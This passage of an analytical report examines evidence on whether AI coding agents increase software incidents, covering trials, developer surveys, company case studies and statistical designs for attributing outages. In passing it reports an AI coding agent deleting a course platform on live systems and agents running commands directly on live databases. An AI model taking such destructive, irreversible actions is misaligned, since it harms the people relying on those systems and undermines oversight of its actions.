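Few trials followed the code after the task was finished. At ANZ Bank, code written with Copilot had fewer bugs and fewer "code smells" (patterns that make code harder to change), but the tasks were short algorithm exercises and nobody had to keep the programs running.

Borg and colleagues tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for the next person to work on. In late 2024, volunteers added a feature to a small recipe-finding web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. Then 75 other developers, almost all of them professionals, each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

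Developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for those who inherited code written by hand. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect in either direction. Code quality scores were almost identical, at 8.49 and 8.44 out of 10.

Only the second stage was randomised. In the first, developers used an assistant if they had said they preferred to, and those who did may have written different code even without one. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second stage submitted a valid solution, which could also have made the groups uneven. The tools were older assistants, and a single new feature can't show what happens to a codebase after a year of agents' changes.

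Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested an agent running on GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses. In the half of the design that resembles the Copilot exercise, they randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements.

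The researchers then asked each student questions about their own program, such as what a particular function was for. Students who had used the agent scored much lower. When all the students had to extend their programs using only the chatbot for help, the agent group did little better than the other group, despite starting from more complete code. Among students whose first programs were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

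This is the closest any of these trials comes to an on-call engineer's situation, repairing code under time pressure. It supports the idea that faults take longer to diagnose in code that nobody wrote by hand, which may be one reason Meta's staff spent more time on each incident. But students working on a small game for extra credit may have cared less about understanding their code than engineers who will be woken up when it fails.

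### Why trials have missed incidents

The code in many of these trials never ran on a live system, so it could not have caused an incident. In METR's first trial, real projects accepted most of the work, but METR stopped measuring once a task had passed review, so it would have counted the shop's thirty-second payment limit as a task completed quickly and well.

A longer follow-up would not have been enough, because incidents are rare. Suppose that 1% of code changes cause an incident, and that AI raises this to 1.2%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of changes they need in each group is then

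n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two incident rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% power. With 0.01 and 0.012, the answer is about 43,000 changes with AI and another 43,000 without. METR's first trial had 246 tasks in total, in which one would expect two or three incidents.

| Incident rate without AI | Incident rate with AI | Changes needed in each group |
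|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | About 43,000 |
| 1% | 1.5% | About 7,700 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |

The formula assumes that each change fails or succeeds independently, but failures cluster within teams. A team with poor tests or a fragile old database will have many incidents, whoever writes its code. If researchers assign whole teams to use AI or not, they have to multiply the number of changes the formula gives by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of changes per team and ρ measures how much more alike changes from the same team are than changes from different teams. With 200 changes per team and a ρ of only 0.01, the multiplier is almost 3, so each group needs about 128,000 changes.

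A big company could run a trial of that size. At 44 pull requests per developer a month, the rate at the customer-support company that He and colleagues studied, each group would need about 480 developers to produce 128,000 changes in six months. The three-company experiments involved enough people for a trial of roughly this size, but their reported results cover completed tasks, code updates and how often developers compiled their code.

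Even a trial this large could give the wrong result if the two groups share a live system, because incidents also affect people outside the group that caused them. Suppose ten engineers take turns on call, five with agents and five without. If the agents' changes cause six extra outages, the engineers without agents will deal with about half of them. Both groups will lose the same amount of planned work to the outages, so comparing them will show no increase in time spent on outages and will make agents look more productive than they are. Code review creates the same problem when engineers without agents have to review the extra changes from those who have them.

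Researchers could avoid this by assigning AI to entire products, each with its own live system, reviewers and on-call staff. They would measure both incidents per change and total incidents on each product, including those caused by commands an agent ran directly. But a company has far fewer separate products than developers, so several companies would probably have to run the trial together and agree on what counts as an incident.

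## What developers and companies say about their own gains

No trial has yet been large enough to count incidents reliably, but researchers can survey thousands of developers within weeks and ask about failures as well as speed. The answers depend on people's memory and judgement. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and people may be no better at judging how often their company's software fails.

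### DORA's 2025 survey

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on answers that 4,867 people gave in June and July 2025. The three-company Copilot experiments happened to have the same number of participants. DORA recruited people through blog posts, emails and social media, and used a survey panel to reach people and industries that these channels tend to miss. About 29% lived in the United States and 14% in the United Kingdom, and 22% worked for organisations with more than 10,000 employees.

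DORA measured AI adoption by combining three answers about the previous three months: how much people relied on AI at work, how much they trusted the quality of its output, and how often they turned to it when they had a problem to solve. People tended to answer all three alike, so DORA treats them as one measure. But a heavy user who distrusts AI gets a lower score than an equally heavy user who trusts it. If distrustful users also check the code more carefully, some of the link between adoption and failures may come from lax checking rather than from AI use itself.

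DORA measured instability by asking people to estimate their change failure rate and their rework rate. Nearly 38% of respondents put their change failure rate above 16%, while DX's industry benchmark is 4%. The samples differ, but the gap also suggests that many people were guessing or defined failure more broadly.

DORA reports its results as standardised effects. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average. A standardised effect of 0.1 means that people one standard deviation higher in AI adoption were, on average, 0.1 standard deviations higher in the outcome. If adoption and instability both follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that someone who moves from the middle of the adoption ranking to the 84th percentile would be expected to move from the middle of the instability ranking to the 54th. DORA's chart of these effects ends at 0.20, so even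 the largest are modest. The effects can't be converted into a number of outages.

People with higher AI adoption reported both higher throughput and higher instability, and the estimate for instability was larger. DORA adjusted for differences among respondents and their workplaces, but calls the results comparisons rather than effects because a single survey can't establish what caused what. For example, a company in a hurry might push its developers both to use AI and to release software before it is ready. Most respondents (61%) never used AI in "agent mode", where it works with little supervision, so the results mostly concern assistants and closely supervised tools.

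DORA found no sign that instability did less harm where AI adoption was higher. Unstable delivery was still associated with worse products and more burnout. DORA was testing some people's argument that instability matters less with AI because developers can also repair faults faster.

More than 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, and 59% said it had improved their code. These opinions can be correct even if deployments fail more often. A developer may write a better function with AI, then send it through tests and approvals designed for fewer changes. DORA favours this kind of explanation, in which AI helps the developer but the organisation stays the same.

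The 2024 survey of about 3,000 people had linked each 25% increase in AI adoption to 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability. The link with throughput changed direction within a year, but nobody can calculate by how much, because DORA also changed how it measured the results. In TechTarget's *Google DORA*, Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, calls the change "not a huge improvement".

In December 2025, DORA (2025) was still telling people to wait for the 2026 survey. Waydev, whose software calculates DORA's metrics, has since described the annual survey as paused. Waydev defends the pause by arguing that AI changes too quickly for a yearly report, although companies lose a way to compare themselves with thousands of others.

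DORA's 2026 guide to the return on AI spending offers a forecast rather than new survey results. DORA expects most companies to follow a "J-curve", in which productivity first dips while developers learn the tools, check their output and adapt the release process, and then rises well above its old level. DORA also says the depth and length of the dip are unpredictable. Almost any disappointing first year fits that forecast, so a company can't use it to tell whether its own dip is temporary.

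### Atlassian's falling time savings

Atlassian, which makes Jira and sells AI coding tools, surveys developers every year about their working conditions. In 2025, it surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in six countries and reported that 99% of developers saved time with AI and 68% saved more than ten hours a week. A year later, only 26% said they saved ten hours or more, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), and 28% found their work noticeably smoother than before AI. *Speeding up coding alone won't translate into business outcomes* (Harris, 2026) also describes growing frustration with the tools.

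The fall shows that developers saved less time only if Atlassian asked a similar mix of people the same question in both years. That is not a safe assumption, because reported savings had earlier risen just as sharply. Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* reports that only 38% of developers said they saved any time at all in 2024. It seems unlikely that AI went from not helping most developers to saving two-thirds of them more than a day a week, and then became much less useful while the models improved.

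The question also covered non-coding work. Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025) attributes significant savings to non-coding tasks, so using AI differently for emails or documentation could change the figure even if programming stayed the same.

A cut-off at ten hours can also exaggerate a small change. Suppose individual savings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two hours. If the average falls from 10.9 hours to 8.7, the share of developers saving more than ten hours falls from 68% to 26%. A headline about that share would suggest that the benefit had collapsed, even though developers still save about 80% as much time on average as before.

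People may also have changed what they compare AI with. In 2025, many could remember doing the same work without it. A developer who has used an agent every day for a year has a less reliable idea of how long a task would take by hand, and may count only the time the latest tool saves over the previous one. Or the savings may really have shrunk because people spend more time on corrections. InfoQ reports that engineering leaders now spend even more time than developers managing and correcting AI output.

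Saving individual developers time doesn't necessarily make their team more productive. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 617 engineering leaders in March 2025, and only 6% reported a significant boost in productivity from AI tools. LeadDev also reports that 90% of the developers in Atlassian's 2025 survey lost at least six hours a week to inefficiencies. Developers can lose the time they save on coding to waiting for decisions or searching for information.

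### The claim that four in five organisations had outages

Undo, which sells debugging tools, paid the research firm Coleman Parkes to run a survey published in October 2026, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). In July and August, the firm surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with complex, mission-critical software.

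Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports that 81% of the leaders surveyed said their organisation's live systems had suffered at least one incident or outage in the previous six months that was "linked to its use of AI-coding tools". The claim that four in five organisations have had outages "as a result of AI code" comes from this figure but overstates it, because the figure could include incidents that were not outages or that AI did not cause. By the tests in the Amazon dispute, a leader could answer yes if AI wrote the code, advised the engineer or ran the command.

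One such incident was enough for a company to answer yes, and large companies have many incidents. Suppose a company has 20 in six months and each has an 8% chance of some link to an AI tool. The chance that at least one has a link is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or 81%. If the company has 100 incidents, a chance of less than 2% for each gives the same result. The survey therefore can't show whether AI played a part in a small or a large share of failures.

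The leaders also said that their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. Without figures from before AI for comparison, these numbers don't show that debugging time has grown. If engineers used to spend 17 hours on each and agents cut coding to 10, debugging would take up a larger share of their time but no more hours.

Other findings in the survey describe problems that Undo's products address. The leaders said that 35% of AI-generated code reached live systems before their teams fully understood it, and 93% said an AI hallucination had led someone to misdiagnose a fault. It is unclear how a senior manager could know the first figure precisely. Of the leaders surveyed, 79% said their release cycles were no faster than before AI. That answer seems the easiest to give accurately, and it best matches independent evidence. Chen and Stratton similarly found much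 more code but no clear rise in finished work.

JetBrains, which sells programming tools, published a survey with milder results in the same month, covering the automated pipelines that build, test and release software. It found that 48.8% of organisations used AI for at least one task connected with these pipelines, but only 8% ran it inside a build or test, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*. Most used it for work around the pipeline, such as reviewing code or finding out why a build had failed.

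The teams that used AI complained that the volume of changes slowed reviews and made reliability hard to assess. They also had trouble tracking which changes AI had made. A company that doesn't track this can only guess whether AI contributed to an outage, which matters for surveys like Undo's.

### What companies report about their successes

Companies have also published accounts of agents doing large amounts of useful work. These accounts give more detail than survey answers, but each company chose what to measure and when to stop measuring.

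In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and conducted 53 interviews with staff. It published the results that December in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. On average, employees said they used Claude for about 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. They also said they would not have done 27% of the AI-assisted work without Claude. This extra work adds to output but is probably worth less than the average task, since nobody had thought it worth the time before. The 50% figure is the employees' own estimate, so it doesn't account for faults they hadn't noticed, and they work for the company that sells Claude.

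Meta's engineers used a stricter measure when they built Forum, a new app for Facebook groups. In *How Meta Built Forum With AI-Native Engineering*, Guo, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain that they counted changes that built correctly and passed both tests and review, rather than lines of code or hours saved. A small team wrote the app from scratch. For much of the work, an agent planned, wrote, tested and corrected a change while an engineer watched and stepped in if it went off course. Other stages still needed an engineer to take part in every round.

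The team put most of its effort into checks that ran before any person saw the code. Automated tests compared each screen with its design. Other agents tapped through the live app as a user would and reported anything that had stopped working. An engineer then approved every change that shipped, with the test results and a recording of the checks attached. Guo and colleagues argue that without such checks an agent only moves the bottleneck from writing code to "reviewing code that looks finished and isn't".

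This directly addresses the review problem that Chen and Stratton found, and the measure is much harder to inflate than a count of code changes. But like METR's first trial, it stops at approval, so it misses faults that appear only later. Forum also started with no old code or long-standing users, and the customer-support company in He and colleagues' study saw its clearest gains in newer code too.

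Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines in 11 days. To check all of the original code in that time, the engineer would have had to read about 100 lines a minute for eight hours a day, so confidence in the result has to come mainly from tests. Bun's existing tests can run against either version because they are mostly written in JavaScript and TypeScript and exercise the program from outside. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has owned Bun since December 2025 and so has an interest in the port looking successful, although the code is public and others can inspect it.

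GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026), one engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two, roughly three to seven times as long, but nobody tested this estimate by doing the same job without AI.

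A line count and a completion date don't show how many faults users later found in either program. A rewrite also may not give users anything new. Its value comes from making software faster, safer or easier to change, and those benefits may take years to appear.

### Why the successes and the failures can both be real

Claude ported Bun, and Claude Code deleted Alexey Grigorev's course platform. One engineer supervised in each case, so the different outcomes came largely from the task. In a port, the old program shows what the new one should do, and the engineer can throw away a bad attempt before any user depends on it. Grigorev's agent was working on live systems with an inventory nobody had checked, and its command took effect at once.

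Good tests reduce the risk of a rewrite but don't remove it. Once the new program goes live, it has the same risks as any other software.

Public accounts of both kinds are also selective. A company has good reason to publish a rewrite it finished in 11 days, particularly if it sells the agent it used, but it usually keeps quiet about one it abandoned after two months. Failures become public when customers lose data or employees talk to reporters, while nobody has a reason to write about an agent correctly fixing a routine bug.

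The number of published stories is weak evidence of how often something happens. If 1,000 companies attempted a rewrite, readers would see 50 success stories whether 100 companies succeeded and half of those published an account, or 500 succeeded and a tenth of those did. The same arithmetic applies to stories about deleted databases.

Companies also choose which tasks to give agents. If they start with well-tested programs and new apps, the early results will be better than later ones from tangled systems. The opposite can happen with incidents, if engineers turn to an agent when something is already broken and they are in a hurry.

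Meta produced both kinds of evidence in the same year. Forum's small team could design its tests and code together, while the leaked incident figures covered a company with thousands of engineers and many older systems. Even if every change to Forum had worked perfectly, one new app would hardly have changed the company's incident total.

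## Attributing a rise in incidents to AI tools

Major incidents at Meta rose 40% in a year when its engineers took up coding agents but also went through layoffs, transfers and a reorganisation. Splitting the total into parts that AI could change separately helps to estimate how much of such a rise comes from AI tools.

### Two identities

incidents = code changes × incidents per change

firefighting hours = incidents × hours per incident

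Both equations are true by definition, so they can show which part grew but not what caused the rise. Some incidents come from something other than a code change, such as a power failure or a command that an agent runs directly on a live database. These still count in the total, so they raise incidents per change even if every change was sound.

The clearest effect of AI tools is on the number of changes. If changes double and incidents per change stay the same, incidents double even though the code is no worse.

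Flawed code and hurried reviews can raise the number of incidents per change, while smaller changes, better tests and AI review can lower it. A larger volume of changes can also make deployments fail more often. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) simulated a year's work by two teams of eight developers, one with strong tests, reviews and release tools and one with weak ones. When AI wrote three-quarters of the changes, the change failure rate rose from 23.5% to 31.4% in the weak team and from 1.8% to 3.2% in the strong one.

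In both simulated teams, writing code faster raised the failure rate more than extra faults did. Releases didn't become more frequent to match, so each deployment carried more changes. If each change has a 2% chance of causing a failure, a deployment of five changes fails about 10% of the time, and a deployment of ten about 18%. The results depend on Alenezi's assumptions, including that developers always had more work waiting. With a fixed amount of work, the weak team's failure rate rose 6.1 percentage points instead of 7.9.

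AI tools can also raise or lower the hours spent on each incident. Engineers may take longer to find a fault when the code is unfamiliar or there are more changes to search through, but an agent can help them search. In the simulation, AI-written code lengthened recovery from a failed deployment by 45% in the weak team and 24% in the strong one. Agents that helped to test, release and repair code written by people shortened recovery by 38% in the weak team and 29% in the strong one.

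Incident duration is the hardest part to measure, because a few very long incidents dominate the average. Suppose a company has nine one-hour incidents and one that lasts 50 hours, for an average of 5.9 hours. If the longest incident next year lasts 20 hours and the other nine still last one hour each, the average falls to 2.9 hours. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report by Davidovič, uses simulations to show that average recovery times are a poor basis for judging trends or making decisions. Researchers at the software company Verica repeated the test and found that shortening incidents by 10% did not reliably lower the calculated average, according to the security magazine CSO.

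Recording habits also affect the average length of incidents. According to GitLab's *Incident Metrics*, the company times an incident from when its impact started or, if nobody recorded the start, from when somebody declared the incident. If engineers recorded the start more often, recorded incidents would get longer with no change in the systems.

An incident's duration is also a poor measure of the work it takes. A two-hour outage takes 6 hours of work if 3 people respond and 60 if 30 do. Nash (2022), in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*, recommends tracking how many people, tools and teams each incident involves.

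### Rival explanations

**Layoffs and transfers** probably make AI tools look worse than they are. When engineers who know a system leave, those who remain may break it more often and take longer to repair it. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* reports that Meta planned to supplement its May layoffs by closing open positions and pushing out people it considered poor performers, so it may have lost some of this knowledge outside the layoffs. Tina says one major IT incident happened ten days after the layoffs, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused it.

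To test this explanation, Meta would need the date of each incident and the number of experienced engineers who had left each system. If incidents rose most where many people left, and no faster where engineers used agents heavily, the departures would better explain the rise. Meta should also check the total hours spent firefighting, not only the share of working time. If a company loses 10% of its staff and its incidents take as many hours as before, the share rises 11% (1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11).

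Meta planned the cuts partly because it expected agents to take over the work. An outage caused by an expert's departure would therefore result from Meta's AI plan, but not from a fault in its agents. An investor judging the plan should count the outage, but it shouldn't affect an engineer's decision about whether to keep using agents.

**Reorganisation** biases the estimate in the same direction. A service may pass to a team that has never repaired it, or a new manager may care less about reliability. Orosz writes that Meta's culture shifted in the early 2020s from moving fast and breaking things to moving fast "with stable infra", and that its leaders dismantled the newer culture in the spring of 2026. A company could compare services that changed teams with services that didn't, at similar levels of AI use.

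That comparison is impossible if every team reorganises and adopts agents in the same week. He and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem at the customer-support company, where the order to double merged pull requests applied to everyone from the same date.

**Traffic growth** also makes AI tools look worse. More users put more load on the same systems, and each failure affects more people, which may raise its severity grade. A company could check for this by looking at the traffic on each service and the share of incidents that heavy load triggered. AI products can also create the load. Raj Rajarajan, a security researcher in London, told the Associated Press that much of today's digital infrastructure was not designed for the computing demands of large AI services. Outages caused by such a product would be related to AI, but not to AI-written code.

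**Changes to severity rules** can bias the estimate either way. The count of major incidents rises if managers start grading a type of failure as "major" and falls if they stop. Metabase, which sells data analysis software, warns that a team that logs every blip will always look worse than one that doesn't. Companies can correct for rule changes by regrading both years' incidents under the same rules. For example, a company might report a rise from 100 major incidents to 140. If the new rules would have put the earlier total at 130, the real increase is 8%, not 40%.

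**Better detection** usually inflates the measured rise, because monitoring software finds failures that nobody would have noticed before. CSO gives the example of backups that fail for a month before the team notices, while customers never do. Better monitoring would log the same fault within an hour. Companies should record who or what discovered each incident. If new monitors found most of the extra incidents and customers reported no more than before, detection would explain much of the rise. If the amount of software grows faster than the monitoring, more failures go unrecorded and the count understates the rise.

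**New safeguards** can make AI tools look safer than they are. If incidents at Amazon have fallen since it tightened its approvals, the extra checks may be hiding a continuing risk from AI tools. Incidents may also have fallen without the checks, because an unusually bad month tends to be followed by a better one. Knowing when the safeguards began, and comparing similar systems without them, would help distinguish these explanations.

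### The outages of November 2026

Security patching is a more complicated rival explanation for a rise in incidents, because AI can create the need for patches without writing any of the code. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), describes a series of failures between 11 and 17 November 2026 at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the US National Security Agency. The FAA's network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years.

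The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack. Microsoft partly blamed a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun to deploy over the summer, and said the outage did not stem from AI or agents. Apple blamed an internal update, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. Neither gave the Associated Press further details, so it is unknown whether AI contributed to the code behind those two failures.

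The NSA's outage has a reported but indirect link to AI. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations rushed to patch them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, including at the NSA. The agency said only that the network was offline during scheduled routine maintenance. Both accounts could be true if the maintenance included the patches.

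If Clayton is right, AI found the flaws, and repairing them took down the network. Such outages are part of AI's total effect on incidents, at least in the short run, but blaming coding agents for them would overstate the risk of the code that agents write. In the longer run, patching might prevent more incidents than it causes, because attackers can no longer use the patched flaws.

To measure this effect, a company could label each change with its purpose, such as a new feature or a security fix, and record when any flaw it repairs entered the code. The October alert came too late to affect Meta's figures, but earlier patching may have affected them.

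A cluster of outages is weak evidence of a common cause. If outages of this size occur independently and average three a week, a week with seven or more will happen by chance once or twice a year.

### An example that neither convicts nor clears AI

Even if a company could rule out every rival explanation, it could still misread its figures. In this invented example, the growth in changes and incidents matches Meta's, and the company has labelled each change by author:

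| | Changes | Incidents | Incidents per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before, all by people | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Year after, by AI | 2,240 | 56 | 2.5 |
| Year after, by people | 960 | 84 | 8.75 |
| Year after, total | 3,200 | 140 | 4.4 |

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the rise from 100 to 140. If incidents are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 8% to 81%. Incidents often cluster, which would widen the interval.

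AI wrote 70% of the changes but accounted for only 40% of the incidents. Incidents from changes written by people fell from 100 to 84, so the whole increase came from AI's changes. An enthusiast could cite the first fact and a critic the second, but neither shows whether AI made the company's systems less reliable.

One reason is that people may keep the riskier work. Suppose the company sorts its changes into routine ones, such as new text on a button, and risky ones, such as moving a live database. These two breakdowns both add up to the totals above:

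| | AI: incidents ÷ changes | People: incidents ÷ changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Breakdown A**, routine | 44 ÷ 2,200 = 2.0% | 4 ÷ 320 = 1.25% |
| **Breakdown A**, risky | 12 ÷ 40 = 30% | 80 ÷ 640 = 12.5% |
| **Breakdown B**, routine | 20 ÷ 2,000 = 1.0% | 14 ÷ 560 = 2.5% |
| **Breakdown B**, risky | 36 ÷ 240 = 15% | 70 ÷ 400 = 17.5% |

In breakdown A, AI is more dangerous than people at both kinds of work, and looks safer overall only because it does so little of the risky kind. This is called Simpson's paradox. In breakdown B, AI is safer at both. The company can't tell from the totals which breakdown is true.

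In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues at Google (2026) studied a large company's code using records of which bytes AI had written. Developers reversed AI-written C++ changes about 10% less often than changes written by people. But the typical AI change was 83% new code, compared with 60% for people, and existing systems may depend less on new code. AI's changes were also larger, with a median of 89 lines compared with 33, and failed to build about 30% more often. Tran and colleagues caution that AI's share of a change may depend on how difficult the task was. The lower reversal rate therefore doesn't show that AI would have done people's work more safely.

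Mixed and undeclared authorship also makes the comparison less reliable, as it does in studies of open-source code. If 192 of the changes credited to people contained undeclared AI code and led to 24 of the incidents, reclassifying them as AI changes would raise the AI incident rate from 2.5% to 3.3% and lower the human rate from 8.75% to 7.8%. Some incidents don't fit either category. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a failure that occurs only when two workers' changes, each valid on its own, are merged. If one worker were an agent and the other a person, the fault could not be attributed to either one alone.

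Review load also affects both groups. The company's reviewers now have 3,200 changes to check instead of 1,000, so they may miss more mistakes in everyone's work. If only 6% of people's changes would have caused incidents with unhurried reviews, those changes would have caused about 58 incidents instead of 84. The other 26 would be an effect of AI, although people wrote the faulty code. If the company used AI to review people's changes and it caught many faults, counting incidents by who wrote the code would instead overstate AI's effect.

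Finally, the comparison by author shows which changes led to incidents more often, but the company wants to know how many incidents it would have had without AI. The table is consistent with all three of the following cases. If the number would have stayed at 100, AI added 40 incidents. If layoffs and traffic would have raised it to 140 anyway, AI added none. If better tests would have cut it to 80, AI added 60.

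### How much faster building must become

Even a correct estimate of the extra incidents doesn't show whether AI was worthwhile, because the company may also have built more software. Suppose firefighting takes up a share f of staff time and then rises 70%, and count all other work as building. To build as much as before in the time that is left, staff must work faster by

(1 − f) ÷ (1 − 1.7f) − 1

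| Firefighting before | Firefighting after | Time left for building | Speed-up needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5% | 91.5% instead of 95% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 17% | 83% instead of 90% | 8.4% |
| 25% | 42.5% | 57.5% instead of 75% | 30% |
| 40% | 68% | 32% instead of 60% | 88% |

A team that already spends much of its week on failures therefore has the most to lose from agents that cause more of them.

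The calculation assumes that AI caused the whole rise. If other causes would have raised firefighting by 35%, the speed-up from AI has to offset only the rest of the increase. The speed-up needed then falls to about 4% for a company that started at 10%, and to about 15% for one that started at 25%.

A count of delivered features already reflects the time lost to firefighting, because staff produced those features in the time they had left. Suppose a company delivers 36% more features with the same number of staff while firefighting rises from 10% to 17% of their time. The 36% is the net gain in output, so subtracting the lost time would count it twice. Per hour of building, staff delivered about 47% more (1.36 × 90 ÷ 83 = 1.47).

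However, a feature count leaves out harm to users and the cost of the AI tools. If the online shop's checkout fails for an afternoon, the shop loses orders and customers lose patience, even if its engineers still finish every planned feature. A company that spends $20 million a year on engineers might deliver 8% more features with AI tools, which would previously have cost it $1.6 million. If the tools cost $1 million and the extra outages cost $800,000 in lost sales, the company is $200,000 worse off.

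The computing resources needed to run software can change too. At the company Tran and colleagues studied, the share of computing power used by functions written mostly by AI grew about 5% more over the year than the share used by functions written mostly by people. For memory, the difference was about 8%. The two groups of functions may have differed in other ways, but a count of features would not reflect these changes in resource use, whatever their cause.

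### Designs that would identify the effect

A company can separate AI's effect from most other explanations by giving agents to different products in different months, in random order. Products still waiting for agents show how layoffs, traffic and new severity rules affect incidents without them. Nobody has to give up agents permanently, which should reduce the refusals that were a problem in METR's second trial. The company should also record the hours people spend on each product's incidents.

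If managers have already chosen the rollout order, researchers can still look for a good comparison group. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) compared Microsoft engineers who used Claude Code or GitHub Copilot's command-line agent in the week of 5 January 2026 with engineers who never used either tool. It covered the 461 days before that week and the 115 days from 5 January onward.

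The study measured merged pull requests, but researchers could apply the same method to teams' incidents. Teams that choose to adopt agents may differ from those that don't, so researchers should also match the two groups on earlier activity, as *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) does for open-source projects.

Alenezi tested how well such methods work on 5,000 simulated teams, where the true effect was known. AI had raised the change failure rate by 4.14 percentage points:

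| Method | Estimated rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Adopters before and after | 4.53 |
| An older form of difference-in-differences | 3.82 |
| A newer form that compares adopters with teams that never adopted | 4.33 |

The before-and-after comparison overestimated the effect by 9% because defects were also rising for other reasons. That error was small only because the simulated background trend was mild. It could be much larger at a company that has just laid off a tenth of its staff. The older method underestimated the effect by 8% because the effect was still growing while later teams were adopting the tools. Only the newer method's confidence interval, from 4.07 to 4.63, included the true effect.

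Assuming a large effect and perfect records, Alenezi estimates that following about 48 teams for a year would give an 89% chance of detecting the effect. Under the same assumptions, testing whether well-run teams are affected less would take 384 teams. A trial that counts rare incidents would need far more data. Alenezi also cites an experiment with one team and 42 changes, in which the failure rate fell from 14.3% to 8.7%. With so few changes, one or two failures could account for the whole difference.

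#### Authorship records

For most companies, the easiest improvement would be to record authorship while people and agents write the code, instead of guessing later. The system that Tran and colleagues used labels the authorship of each byte, so it can handle changes written partly by AI and partly by a person. But the study combined simple AI suggestions with agents' work, and could not separate newer models from older ones. A company studying incidents would want both distinctions, along with a log of the commands that agents run on live systems.

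Companies also need to link authorship records to failures. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company that traces some outages to a particular change and even to the lines responsible. Combining these traces with byte-level authorship records would show how often AI wrote the lines behind an outage. It would still miss outages that no single change caused, and faults that overworked reviewers let through.

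#### Root causes judged without knowing the author

Investigators may judge a failure differently if they know AI was involved. *WhatsCode* (2025), an account of AI tools at WhatsApp, reports that AI-generated and human-written code had similar bug rates, but that people's perception of risk was biased when AI-generated code failed. Some reviewers also accepted AI's changes as harmless and felt no responsibility for them. Either this bias or the reviewers' attitude could distort a postmortem.

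A company could guard against this by removing names and AI labels from its incident records and having two investigators judge each case separately before they learn who or what wrote the code. The investigators might still recognise an agent's style, so the company should ask them to guess the author and check how often they are right.

They should also be able to name several causes. Nash objects to the term "root cause" because it creates an artificial stopping point, and quotes the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who calls it "simply the place where you stop looking any further". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls for a specific claim about which action changed the state of the system, and how. "The agent replaced the current list of servers with an old one" would qualify, unlike "the agent was at fault".

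Investigators can then ask whether the incident would have happened without that action. This tests the explanation but doesn't prove it. If an engineer repeats the task without the agent and nothing breaks, that may be because the system has changed since the incident.

#### Changes of similar size and risk

Comparing similar changes would distinguish between the two breakdowns in the invented example. The company in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* uses AI models to predict each change's risk, and scores like these could be used to compare agents' riskiest changes with people's. The comparison should also stay within one codebase where possible, because *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that differences between projects accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long pull requests took to resolve.

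Adjusting for the size of a change needs more care, because AI may make changes larger. If agents turn a 30-line change into a 90-line one and the extra lines cause an outage, comparing it only with other 90-line changes hides part of the harm. Researchers should therefore report the result both with and without an adjustment for size. To adjust for risk, they should use facts fixed before anyone wrote the code, such as which system the task affects.

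Comparing agents' changes with human ones will get harder as AI's share of code grows. By March 2026, AI had written about 69% of the new code in major languages at the company Tran and colleagues studied, counting only code whose author was known. If people eventually write only what agents can't, few human changes will be left to compare.

#### Systems closed to agents

Some companies keep agents away from their most sensitive systems, such as the ledger that records payments. They can check whether agents' code explains a rise in incidents by comparing those systems with the ones open to agents. If incidents rose 40% on both, something other than agents' code probably caused much of the rise. If they rose 40% on the open systems and 30% on the closed ones, incidents on the open systems rose only about 8% relative to the closed ones (1.40 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 1.08).

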